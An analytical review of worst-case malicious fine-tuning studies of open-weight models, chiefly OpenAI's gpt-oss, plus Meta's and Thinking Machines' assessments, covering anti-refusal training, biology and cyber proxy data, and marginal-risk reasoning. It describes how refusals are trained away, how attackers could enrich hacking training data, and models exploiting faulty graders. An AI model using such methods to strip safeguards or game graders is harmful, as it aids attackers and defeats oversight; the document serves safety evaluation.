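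Wallace and colleagues call their estimate of 367 attempts naive, and it is very rough. The formula assumes that a model will eventually solve every challenge if it keeps trying. If gpt-oss can't solve some challenges at all, its score will level off, possibly below 75%. The main results used 16 attempts per challenge, so if the curve is based on those results, the estimate is more than 20 times the number of attempts tested. Elsewhere, they say that reaching 50% would take hundreds of attempts, but their formula implies that it would take at most half as many as reaching 75%, or about 180.

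Whether needing several hundred attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many when searching open-source code for flaws in a private test environment. On a live system, an attacker who failed that often would find it hard to stay unnoticed.

### Was the model or the data the limit?

Wallace and colleagues think cybersecurity training had little to add. Anti-refusal training and the browser, which had helped most in biology, made little difference here. The original gpt-oss never refused the tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures were in general skills that gpt-oss had already practised extensively, such as not guessing an answer too early and not giving up on a promising approach.

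The claim about refusals may be slightly too strong. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model from Meta, also tested gpt-oss-120b on Cybench and found that it sometimes gave general advice on a challenge without trying to solve it. The report suggests that these "soft refusals" may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest challenges. But Wallace and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss with anti-refusal training, and it too scored below o3, so soft refusals were probably not hiding much ability.

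Zhuo and colleagues got larger gains from a similar number of challenges. They used two other models to solve 274 public CTFs, kept 486 successful attempts, and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate them. The Qwen3 models' scores rose by up to 9.9 points across three benchmarks, including Cybench. These models had probably had less practice than gpt-oss at working in a terminal and may mainly have learned how to do this, which would fit OpenAI's explanation.

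The study by Zhuo and colleagues also suggests how an attacker could get more out of the same public material. They used write-ups to help models solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, then removed the hints from the training examples. They also varied details such as file locations between attempts and used more than one model to generate solutions. All three measures helped. Wallace and colleagues describe none of them, and their blocks kept write-ups out of both training and testing, a restriction that an attacker who doesn't need a clean test score has no reason to adopt.

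OpenAI could also have given gpt-oss more variety by training it on more than 264 challenges. Zhuo and colleagues assembled 658 and automated their setup, which takes about half a second per challenge, compared with up to an hour for an expert. The models in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained on 9,464 synthetic attempts, produced without running the challenges. That number isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 264 because in RL a model makes many attempts at each challenge.

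A more serious limitation is the kind of task OpenAI trained on. Keeping the professional challenges for the final test was good practice, but it left the training data easier than an attacker's would be. Wallace and colleagues also concede that their data covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A CTF player knows that somebody has planted a weakness, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day has to decide where to look in a much larger program and may find nothing. An attacker who already holds undisclosed vulnerabilities could build training tasks from them, and OpenAI had no equivalent tasks.

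CTFs also give a model little practice at long operations. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines. OpenAI describes no training data for the cyber ranges, and its synthetic protocol errors were meant for troubleshooting in biology. Training directly on ranges would have been difficult because gpt-oss failed them all without hints. But OpenAI had partial solutions for its ranges, and starting the model from those might have let it succeed at some.

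The training data could have contributed to the failures even though most of them were general. A model may drop a promising approach because it manages its time badly, or because it doesn't know enough about security to see that the approach is promising. Longer hacking tasks might also have taught the model to manage its time. Training separate copies on a quarter, a half and all of the challenges would help show whether scores were still rising with more data. If they levelled off early, more challenges of the same kind would be unlikely to help. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

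OpenAI's explanation is therefore fairly convincing for CTFs, since a well-practised model probably learned little from 264 more challenges. But it is much less convincing for real attacks, because the training data contained no tasks like them and every model scored the same on the only tests that came close.

### Progress since August 2025

The 0% on the cyber ranges is now badly out of date. AISI has tested newer models on its own ranges, which differ from OpenAI's. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also completed a second range that no model had finished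 before.

Those networks were small and undefended. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

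Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

All of these are closed models, but The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts one leading open-weight model only about four months behind on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. A developer who repeated the gpt-oss test today might well start from a model that sometimes completes a long attack. An attacker could then improve that model further with RL on cyber ranges, because there would be successes to reward. A developer whose proxy dataset contained only CTFs would miss that improvement.

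## How is hazardous training data obtained from experts, in-house sources and synthetic generation?

A developer can get hazardous training data by paying experts to write it, reusing data it made for another purpose, or generating it with a language model. OpenAI did all three for the biology half of the gpt-oss study. The cybersecurity half needed these sources much less because competition organisers had already published hundreds of challenges with a way to grade them.

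### What experts contribute

OpenAI's main outside source of biological expertise was Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. OpenAI says it designed its long-form questions on biological threats with Gryphon because the firm had experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work.

Writing a useful task requires knowing what would stop an attacker, since there is little point in training a model on steps that people already manage. Gryphon has also studied this for Anthropic. In a written statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, Rocco Casagrande describes workshops in which Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse were most dangerous and which knowledge gaps currently prevent them. Anthropic wanted the answers so that it could train its models not to help. Someone building a proxy dataset needs much the same information to decide which skills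 to cover. But if several developers get it from one consultancy, all of their datasets could miss a barrier that its experts overlook.

Experts have to write the tasks, supply the answers and check the grader. For the long-form questions, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview without the usual safety measures as the grader, presumably because the finished model might have refused to read the answers. OpenAI compared the grader's scores with a biosecurity expert's and revised the scoring guide in response to the expert's comments. Checking the grader is even more important in reinforcement learning than in testing, because a model trained against a faulty grader can learn to exploit the fault.

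Developers also need experts as test subjects. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) evaluated GPT-4 with biology experts and students and found that it improved their accuracy mildly at most.

WMDP, the public set of questions on hazardous knowledge that OpenAI used in its biology training, gives one indication of what expert questions cost. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of its 3,668 multiple-choice questions at over $200,000, or about $55 each. Multiple-choice questions are among the cheaper kinds of expert work, but even at ten times that price, a thousand tasks would cost about $550,000, less than the seven-figure computing budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. A large developer can afford that, so the harder problem is probably finding enough people with the right experience and getting enough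 of their time.

For *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology requests, 15 experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous or near-unanimous support. The team then looked for themes the prompts had missed and wrote more prompts to cover them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their own data, and a similar check would have shown where those gaps were.

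Prompts like these don't include reference answers. The prompts alone are enough for anti-refusal training, where the grader only has to check whether the model complied. To teach a model a skill, the developer also needs correct answers, and producing them takes most of the expertise.

### How scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench

The clearest account of expert authoring in the gpt-oss study concerns TroubleshootingBench, although OpenAI built it as a test and not as training data.

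Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote the questions. Each scientist listed every step, reagent and piece of equipment in a protocol from their own laboratory work. They then thought of three ways someone might carry out a step wrongly, and wrote the questions by describing how the experiment would turn out in each case.

Because the author chose the error, they know the answer without running an experiment. They have also done the procedure, so they have some idea of which steps go wrong in practice and what the failure looks like, which someone who had only read about it would have to guess.

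However, the method is expensive. OpenAI kept only 52 of the more than 100 protocols it received, which roughly doubles the cost of each one it used. It also needed a separate group of 12 experts for the human baseline, since authors can't fairly take a test they wrote. The questions are also still invented, so they can only cover mistakes their authors understand. Many experiments fail for reasons nobody discovers, and those failures can't be turned into questions with answers.

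### Why the same question can't train and test a model

OpenAI used all 52 protocols for testing. It could not also train on them, because a model can memorise the questions it trains on. They would have made good training data, since they were closer than anything else OpenAI describes to the skill in which gpt-oss lagged furthest behind the experts.

Dividing the set would have made the test less precise. If a model answers a proportion p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n randomly chosen questions will typically vary by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For a model that gets 36% right, close to the human threshold on this test, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points with 52 questions. Setting aside half the protocols for training would raise it to about 9.4 points, and only a very large gap between the model and the experts would be distinguishable from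 chance variation.

OpenAI had three questions for each of 52 protocols, 156 in all, and tested both people and models on only one per protocol. Training a model on the other 104 would still expose it to every procedure in the test, so a developer has to divide such a set by protocol. The protocols OpenAI rejected aren't in the test, and some of them might have been usable for training after repair, but wrong answers do harm in training tasks too.

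To use every protocol for both training and testing, a developer could train one copy of the model on half of them and test it on the other half, then swap the halves for a fresh copy. This doubles the training cost, and because each copy learns from only half the data, the results would understate what training on all of it could do. But a large developer can buy more computing time much more easily than it can find another 52 good protocols.

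The choice mattered less in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could stop using its collegiate CTF challenges as a test and still have the professional ones. In biology, it had no comparable set of harder questions to test with.

Developers have good reason to put their best questions into tests, because they can reuse a private test on many later models and a safety committee needs a score it can trust. An attacker needs at most a rough check that training worked, and can use nearly all the questions for training. Even if both hired equally good experts and paid for the same number of questions, the attacker would probably end up with more training data.

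### Why public hazard sets leave out the worst material

Public question sets save the developer the cost of hiring experts, but their creators have usually made them less hazardous on purpose. Li and colleagues, for example, explain how they did this for WMDP.

The WMDP benchmark is designed to let researchers measure hazardous knowledge and remove it from models without giving attackers a public collection of truly sensitive information. It sorts knowledge into three levels: general science, which a model should keep; specialist knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous information, closely related to it, or a component of it; and directly dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level.

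Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for Li and colleagues' benchmark, and the team excluded any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls. Li and colleagues also left out some subjects entirely because they judged that a public benchmark couldn't safely list every area of dual-use biology. They say that most of the questions on building a biological agent cover knowledge a low-skilled person could readily find online. A model with a web browser, like gpt-oss, would gain little from training on such facts.

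Li and colleagues tested whether the middle level is a good stand-in for the top one, using a private set of 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. When they applied unlearning, a technique for removing knowledge from a trained model, both scores fell by similar amounts. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

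This is fairly good evidence for using WMDP as a test, but much weaker evidence for using it as training data. A test only requires that models which know the public answers also tend to know the private ones, whereas training requires that learning the public answers teaches a model the private ones. Learning one fact often doesn't help a model with a related one. The unlearning result doesn't settle whether it would here, because the technique was rather blunt and also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues would have preferred to keep. A method that erases a whole area of knowledge will lower both scores, even if the public questions contain nothing that would help with the private ones.

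Li and colleagues also point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, a model trained on the questions could learn all 3,668 answers and be no better at planning.

A developer that relies on sets like this is therefore training on data from which experts have removed the most useful parts. Removing them was right for a public benchmark, but for a worst-case test the developer has to fill the gap with private material.

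### Reusing in-house data

Data that a developer already has is much cheaper. OpenAI took its browsing tasks from Deep Research's training, and it had already used the same kind of anti-refusal training on other models, including ChatGPT Agent. Such data already works with the company's training system, including its graders, and reusing it doesn't require showing hazardous material to outside experts.

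The drawback of in-house data is that it was made for another purpose. Practice at searching the web helps in biology, as in most subjects, but OpenAI's Deep Research tasks were unlikely to teach gpt-oss why a particular experiment had failed. Deep Research happened to need a skill that also raises scores on biology tests, but a developer can't rely on its products needing every skill it wants to test.

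OpenAI did not use a more obviously relevant source, the hazardous documents that its filters had removed from gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting these back might have made the model more capable than RL alone did, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. RL can't use documents directly, so to use these OpenAI would have needed to do more pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text.

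Wallace and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that extra biology text wouldn't have helped much. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose developers had not cut its biology data in the same way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker might gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology text.

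The comparison is useful, but it measures the effect of halving several general biology datasets, so it doesn't answer the question about the filtered-out documents. Half of a large collection probably still contains most of the important facts. Removing a few specialised documents could have a different effect, because their facts may appear nowhere else. The two models also differ in other ways that could have hidden a modest loss. The direct experiment would be to train a copy of gpt-oss on the filtered-out documents and test it again.

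### Generating errors with a model

OpenAI's synthetic data consisted of laboratory protocols from the internet into which o3 had put deliberate errors for gpt-oss to find.

The approach relies on mistakes being much easier to make than to find. o3 can introduce errors that it couldn't find itself, so its weakness at troubleshooting doesn't necessarily make the tasks easy. A record of what o3 changed can serve as the answer key, so the grader only has to check whether gpt-oss found the change, and nobody has to pay an expert to write the task. A thousand protocols with ten different errors each would make 10,000 tasks, compared with 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench.

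Using o3 to plant mistakes may well limit the kinds of mistake in the training data. o3 can plant only mistakes that it can think of, and it learned about laboratory work mainly from text. Published protocols describe what worked. If experienced scientists know that a step tends to fail when someone rushes it, but nobody has written this down, o3 is unlikely to come up with it. A model would most need practice with mistakes like this, because it can't look up the answer either.

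The errors are also unsuitable for some purposes because o3 put them in the instructions. In a real laboratory, the instructions are often correct and the person has carried them out badly. A model can get very good at checking written instructions without learning to work out what somebody did wrong in the lab. OpenAI asked the people who wrote TroubleshootingBench for mistakes in carrying out the instructions.

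Some answer keys will also be wrong. Many protocols tolerate small changes, so altering a step might not affect the experiment, and gpt-oss would then earn a reward for calling a harmless change a mistake. A protocol from the internet may also have contained a real error before o3 altered it. If gpt-oss identified that error instead, it could miss the reward despite giving a correct answer.

The training also allows shortcuts. If o3 changes a volume in one step but not the total in a later step, gpt-oss can find the error by checking the arithmetic. It may also have been able to look up the original protocol, because Wallace and colleagues blocked websites for the ProtocolQA test but don't mention doing so during the biology training. In that case, it would have learned to rely on a method that was unavailable in the test. These shortcuts might partly explain why the extra data didn't bring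 the model up to the experts' level.

Experts could catch some of these problems by reviewing a sample. Checking a hundred tasks takes much less time than writing them, and would show roughly how many contain a real error and a correct answer. Noticing which errors were missing from the whole set would be harder, because the reviewers would need something to compare it with, such as a laboratory's own records of what had gone wrong.

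### Keeping the data secure and legal

Hazardous data needs protection even when each item seems fairly harmless, because a well-organised collection can save an attacker a lot of work. Researchers who don't want to weaken their questions as much as Li and colleagues did can restrict access instead. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks, publishes two example evaluations and restricts access to the full set of 107. It describes this as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

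Wallace and colleagues describe their procedure only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights. A developer has to guard such weights at least as carefully as the data, because a thief could use them immediately, without first having to train a model as they would with a stolen dataset.

US export law also restricts who can work on the data. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that the rules cover some information about pathogens and toxins as well as the materials. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American company could therefore need a licence to show some of this information to a Canadian scientist in its San Francisco office.

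Two sets of US export rules govern what companies can share with foreign experts. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses, and allow companies to share some biological information with nationals of many allied countries without a licence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including biological agents modified for military use, and require authorisation to share information about it with almost any foreign national. Getting authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say that companies may respond by using only US experts or by testing less.

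Their article is about evaluations, but training data should raise the same problem, since the rules depend mainly on what the information is and who receives it. Both sets of rules exempt public information, which makes public datasets easier to use than anything an expert writes from experience. TroubleshootingBench is valuable because its protocols aren't online, but for the same reason the exemption wouldn't cover a protocol that contained controlled information about a dangerous pathogen.

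Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model's output may be controlled information even if the model was trained entirely on public data, because it can combine that data in new ways. A developer could therefore generate a synthetic dataset without hiring any experts and still need a licence before a foreign colleague could check it.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues support clearer guidance and narrow exceptions for approved organisations. They point out that the agencies can already issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated sharing with named people. That would suit a developer that works with the same few experts on each release.

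## What have other developers of open-weight models done?

Good specialist data is slow and expensive to assemble, and two developers that have published risk assessments since gpt-oss, Thinking Machines and Meta, do not describe training on it. Thinking Machines trained its models to stop refusing and then tested them. Meta assessed one model in its released form and deliberately left out malicious fine-tuning. Its model card for another model mentions only tests of the released version.

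| Model | Developer | Refusals trained away? | Trained on biology or hacking data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Code World Model (assessment dated May 2026) | Meta | No | No |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (July 2026) | Thinking Machines | Yes | None described |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Meta | None described | None described |

"None described" means only that the developer's account doesn't mention this training. A company might do it but not disclose it, since the data is hazardous. Two companies are also a small sample of an industry that includes Google, NVIDIA, Mistral and several large Chinese developers.

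### Thinking Machines trained away refusals

Thinking Machines is an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. Its two open-weight models are Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it relied on three kinds of test: its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities".

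That description sounds like OpenAI's procedure, and the company credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of work, but the study it then describes is narrower. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of offensive cybersecurity and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It reports that these versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

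Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both describe the same versions as "refusal-suppressed variants intended to estimate latent capability with safeguards removed". Latent capability is what a model can already do but declines to do. None of the three documents mentions training on biology, chemistry or hacking tasks, so the study, as described, used only anti-refusal training. The company doesn't say what data it used for that training or how much.

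A test like this could still capture much of what a full one would, judging by the gpt-oss results. Wallace and colleagues credited most of their improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser. Inkling was already good at searching, and scored 77.1% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the retrained versions had a browser during the dangerous-capability tests. If they didn't, the results probably understate what an attacker could get from those versions.

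Thinking Machines also doesn't publish scores for the models without refusals. The safety scores in the two model cards are for the released models, on tests of whether they refuse the right requests. On the adversarial part of one such test, FORTRESS, the company reports 78% for Inkling and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker who fine-tuned both would remove most of that difference. The company accepts that refusals aren't a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model, but readers can't check its account of how the models performed without them.

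FAR.AI, one of the four outside organisations, also tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, which is a useful check on the company's own work. The check would be more useful if it covered the retrained versions, but the company says only that the outside testers had early access to Inkling.

The missing domain data matters more if, as Thinking Machines suggests, much of what a model knows about hazardous biology comes from documents containing specific protocols, conditions and results, and the model couldn't work it out by general reasoning. Developers could then make a model safer by leaving those documents out of its pretraining data. But an attacker who had the documents could try to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning. A test that only removes refusals would miss this, so it would reveal less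 about the worst case as filtering improved.

The company calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well might rediscover what the developer removed. It doesn't say whether it filtered Inkling's data this way. The model card mentions filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", which is too vague to settle the question.

### Meta tested its models as released

Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built for writing and reasoning about code. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta compares CWM with three other open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick) and concludes that releasing it would add no meaningful risk.

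CWM solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, and gpt-oss solved 11. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers, even with detailed information about the target and help whenever they got stuck. CWM also did not clearly lead on any of the biology and chemistry tests. The report is dated May 2026 and compares CWM with models from 2025, but newer models would probably have been harder to beat, so this doesn't weaken the conclusion.

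Meta had specialist protocols that could have served as training data, but it used them for testing. Working with Frontier Design Group and outside experts, it chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. The experts wrote 60 detailed protocols, including variants, for these organisms, and Meta drew 400 multiple-choice questions from this work for its test. It also tested CWM on WMDP and BioLP-Bench, two public sets that OpenAI had used for training.

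Meta says it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumes that a potential malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development".

### Is the attacker an expert?

Meta's assumption reasonably describes most people who might misuse a model, but a non-expert can download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. The assumption therefore justifies skipping anti-refusal training only if no expert is willing to publish such a version of CWM.

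The assumption is more defensible for domain training, which takes more money and rarer data. Fewer people could do it well, and some of them would keep the result to themselves. But a security company might train CWM to find vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons and publish the improved model, which attackers could then use.

It also fits poorly with the dangers Meta set out to assess. One of the two biological outcomes in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concerns highly skilled actors acquiring high-impact weapons. The cybersecurity outcomes are an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days. A group able to attempt any of these could probably recruit someone who knows how to fine-tune a model.

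Fine-tuning also requires less expertise than it used to. Unsloth, which distributes software for running and fine-tuning models, offers ready-made notebooks and a few lines of code for loading Meta's later model Muse Glimmer. Services like Tinker handle the computing for their customers, though they can also monitor the fine-tuning and cut off a customer.

Meta doesn't defend the assumption very strongly. It says a more comprehensive cybersecurity evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, and that it plans to include the results in future reports.

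Leaving out anti-refusal training probably made little difference to CWM's biology results. Meta saw few refusals on these tests, and the highest rates it mentions are 3% to 4%, for gpt-oss on Meta's own two tests. Leaving out domain training is the larger omission. CWM scored lowest of the four models on WMDP's biology questions, with 78.1% against 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, and a model that scores badly because it lacks knowledge may improve a lot with training in the subject. Still, if training had only brought CWM level with Llama 4 Maverick, an attacker would have gained little, because that model was already free to download.

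### Meta's later releases

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for use on personal computers. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta didn't consider the model capable enough to fall under its rules for frontier AI but assessed it anyway. For chemistry and biology, it ran six benchmarks and a set of tests on the bottlenecks that stop real attackers. It rated the risk "moderate or lower".

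Meta did not separately assess Muse Glimmer's cyber risk. It gave the model the same rating as Muse Spark 1.0, a larger model, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. This inference is reasonable for the model as released, but it is less reliable once people can retrain the model. A small model that is weaker overall may still become better than a larger one at a single task if someone trains it on that task.

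Meta's model card doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, and refers readers to the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for details of its methods. Because a model card is a summary, the omission is weak evidence that Meta did none.

In October 2026, Meta released a far larger open-weight model, with 816 billion parameters, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and says the model met its release criteria. That does not establish whether the extra training would survive fine-tuning.

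OpenAI hasn't repeated its own full procedure every time either, as its release of gpt-oss-safeguard showed.

### Why marginal risk makes domain data seem unnecessary

Thinking Machines and Meta both justified their releases mainly on marginal risk, comparing their models with open-weight models that anyone could already download. Supporting a claim about marginal risk takes much less domain data than supporting one about absolute risk.

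Suppose a model scores r on some dangerous task as released, and malicious fine-tuning would raise its score by g. An attacker who switches from the best existing open model to a new one, and fine-tunes whichever one they use, gains

(r_new + g_new) − (r_old + g_old)

If fine-tuning raises both models' scores equally, the two g terms cancel, leaving r_new − r_old, which the developer can measure without fine-tuning either model. For example, if both models score 50 as released and would both score 65 after fine-tuning, the new model adds nothing over the old one, and the developer can tell this from the two scores of 50.

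Poor training data matters less for the same reason. If a weak dataset raised both models' scores by 5 points when an attacker's would raise them by 15, the difference between the models would still be right. The error doesn't cancel when a developer measures absolute risk. To know whether a model could reach OpenAI's High level, the developer has to estimate r_new + g_new, and weak data would make that estimate 10 points too low.

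The argument is sound if the two gains are about equal, but they might not be. A model whose developer filtered out hazardous documents may gain more from training on them than one that has already done so. A model built for code may gain more from biology training than a general one. The kinds of input a model accepts also matter. Inkling can process images, so an attacker could train it on photographs of failed experiments, which would be useless for the text-only gpt-oss. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use, but it doesn't explain how it tested this.

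Checking whether the gains are equal would require training both the new model and a rival on the same domain data. None of these developers reports doing so. OpenAI trained only gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues explain that they lacked the capacity to do the same with every comparison model. Training even one rival would have been informative. If the rival worked with the same training system, this would have taken more computing time but no new data.

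### How small steps add up

A developer can judge marginal risk correctly for every release and still contribute to a dangerous outcome, because small increases in risk can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warn. Developers have already used earlier releases as baselines for later ones. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with Chinese open-weight models, and Meta then used gpt-oss as one of its comparisons for CWM.

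Imprecise tests make it easier to miss small increases in capability that add up across releases. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Meta's 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss extends 8.8 points either side of its score. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that scores 5 points above the last. Each could truthfully say that its model was within the margin of error of the best one already available, yet together they would have raised the best score by 25 points.

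Meta's own measurements show something similar. In the table below, the results for the first two models come from the assessment of CWM, and those for the other two come from the Muse Glimmer card. Meta tested all four without malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Human pathogens | Virology | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4% | 27.3% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.1% | 40.7% | 47.4% |
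| Gemma4-31B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.6% | 48.0% | 58.9% |

Most of the differences between adjacent rows are smaller than the margin of error for gpt-oss on the same test, but scores rise by 17 to 21 points from the top row to the bottom, which is probably not all due to chance. The exact differences are uncertain because Meta may have changed some test settings between the two assessments. A higher score on questions like these also doesn't translate directly into a greater ability to cause harm.

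Wallace and colleagues also warn that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. In the table, Gemma4-31B has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and scored slightly higher on all three tests. Muse Glimmer, about the same size as Gemma4-31B, beat gpt-oss on the pathogen test and trailed it on the other two. A compressed version of Muse Glimmer runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a hobbyist can buy.

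Thinking Machines recognises part of the problem. It calls the finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to that frontier. Its conclusion about Inkling still rests on the comparison with other open models. That comparison is fairly convincing for a model in Inkling's position, but it gives the company no fixed point at which to stop. To set one, the company would have to estimate absolute risk, which would require the domain data it has so far managed without.

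### How far open models are behind the frontier

When open-weight models are less capable, it matters less if developers underestimate the effect of fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, The Decoder reported a lag of about four months, but that figure is for one leading open-weight model on narrow tasks. The gap could be larger on long attacks.

The gap between open and closed models varies a lot across general tests. When Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, it published a comparison that included GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, against 89.5% for the best closed model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 62.1% against 80.0%. It beat one of the closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on both tests. Inkling scored well below GLM 5.2, with 63.8% and 54.3%, which supports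 Thinking Machines' claim that stronger open models were already available, at least in general ability.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't surpass o3 overall, which was reassuring because o3 was below High. Closed models have since become much more capable, so being four months behind them would be less reassuring. As Thinking Machines notes, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

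Fine-tuning could also narrow the gap. If training on good hacking data would make an open model much better at hacking, an attacker's version may be less than four months behind. Testing models as released, or with only their refusals removed, can't show this.

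## What data could a well-resourced adversary hold that a developer lacks?

A company or a state weapons programme could hold records that a developer can't buy or generate, such as years of failed experiments or a stock of undisclosed software vulnerabilities. A novice would have nothing like this, so the gpt-oss test is much better evidence about novices than about organisations with data of their own. How much this matters depends on whether such organisations would gain anything from a language model, which is disputed.

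### Four kinds of actor

Developers rarely specify what data their imagined attacker has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Some use labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and others describe no attacker.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang places data under infrastructure, treating freely downloadable datasets as available to anyone and proprietary codebases as privileged access. This is reasonable, but two groups with identical laboratories and budgets can hold very different records, depending on their work over the past ten years.

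The table compares OpenAI's proxy datasets with the data four kinds of actor probably hold. Most of the actors' records are secret, so the comparisons are inferences from the work each actor does.

| Actor | Data the actor probably holds | OpenAI's proxy data in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Public material | Richer |
| Skilled small group | Public material, plus members' own notes and know-how | Broader, but possibly poorer in the group's speciality |
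| Company with proprietary data | Unpublished experimental records, including failures; private code and vulnerability findings | Poorer in the company's own field, richer outside it |
| State programme | Physical test results, undisclosed vulnerabilities, logs of past operations | Probably much poorer wherever the programme has been active |

A small group of scientists or security testers may know a narrow subject better than anyone OpenAI consulted. They are unlikely to match the range of OpenAI's data, but they may have more time. According to METR, OpenAI considered outside reviewers' recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The longest time horizon in Zhang's scheme starts at six months, which is enough time for a small group to write tasks in its own speciality, see which ones improved the model, and replace the rest.

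When a company's scientists run experiments to develop a product, most of the results stay in the company's files. Rittig (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, notes that chemical companies hold large amounts of process data that nobody else can train on. OpenAI could hire scientists from such a company to write questions, but it would still not have the company's records.

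But these records cover only what the company has worked on. A firm that makes enzymes for washing powder might know a great deal about growing harmless microbes and nothing about pathogens. OpenAI's collection would cover pathogens better but have less on growing harmless microbes.

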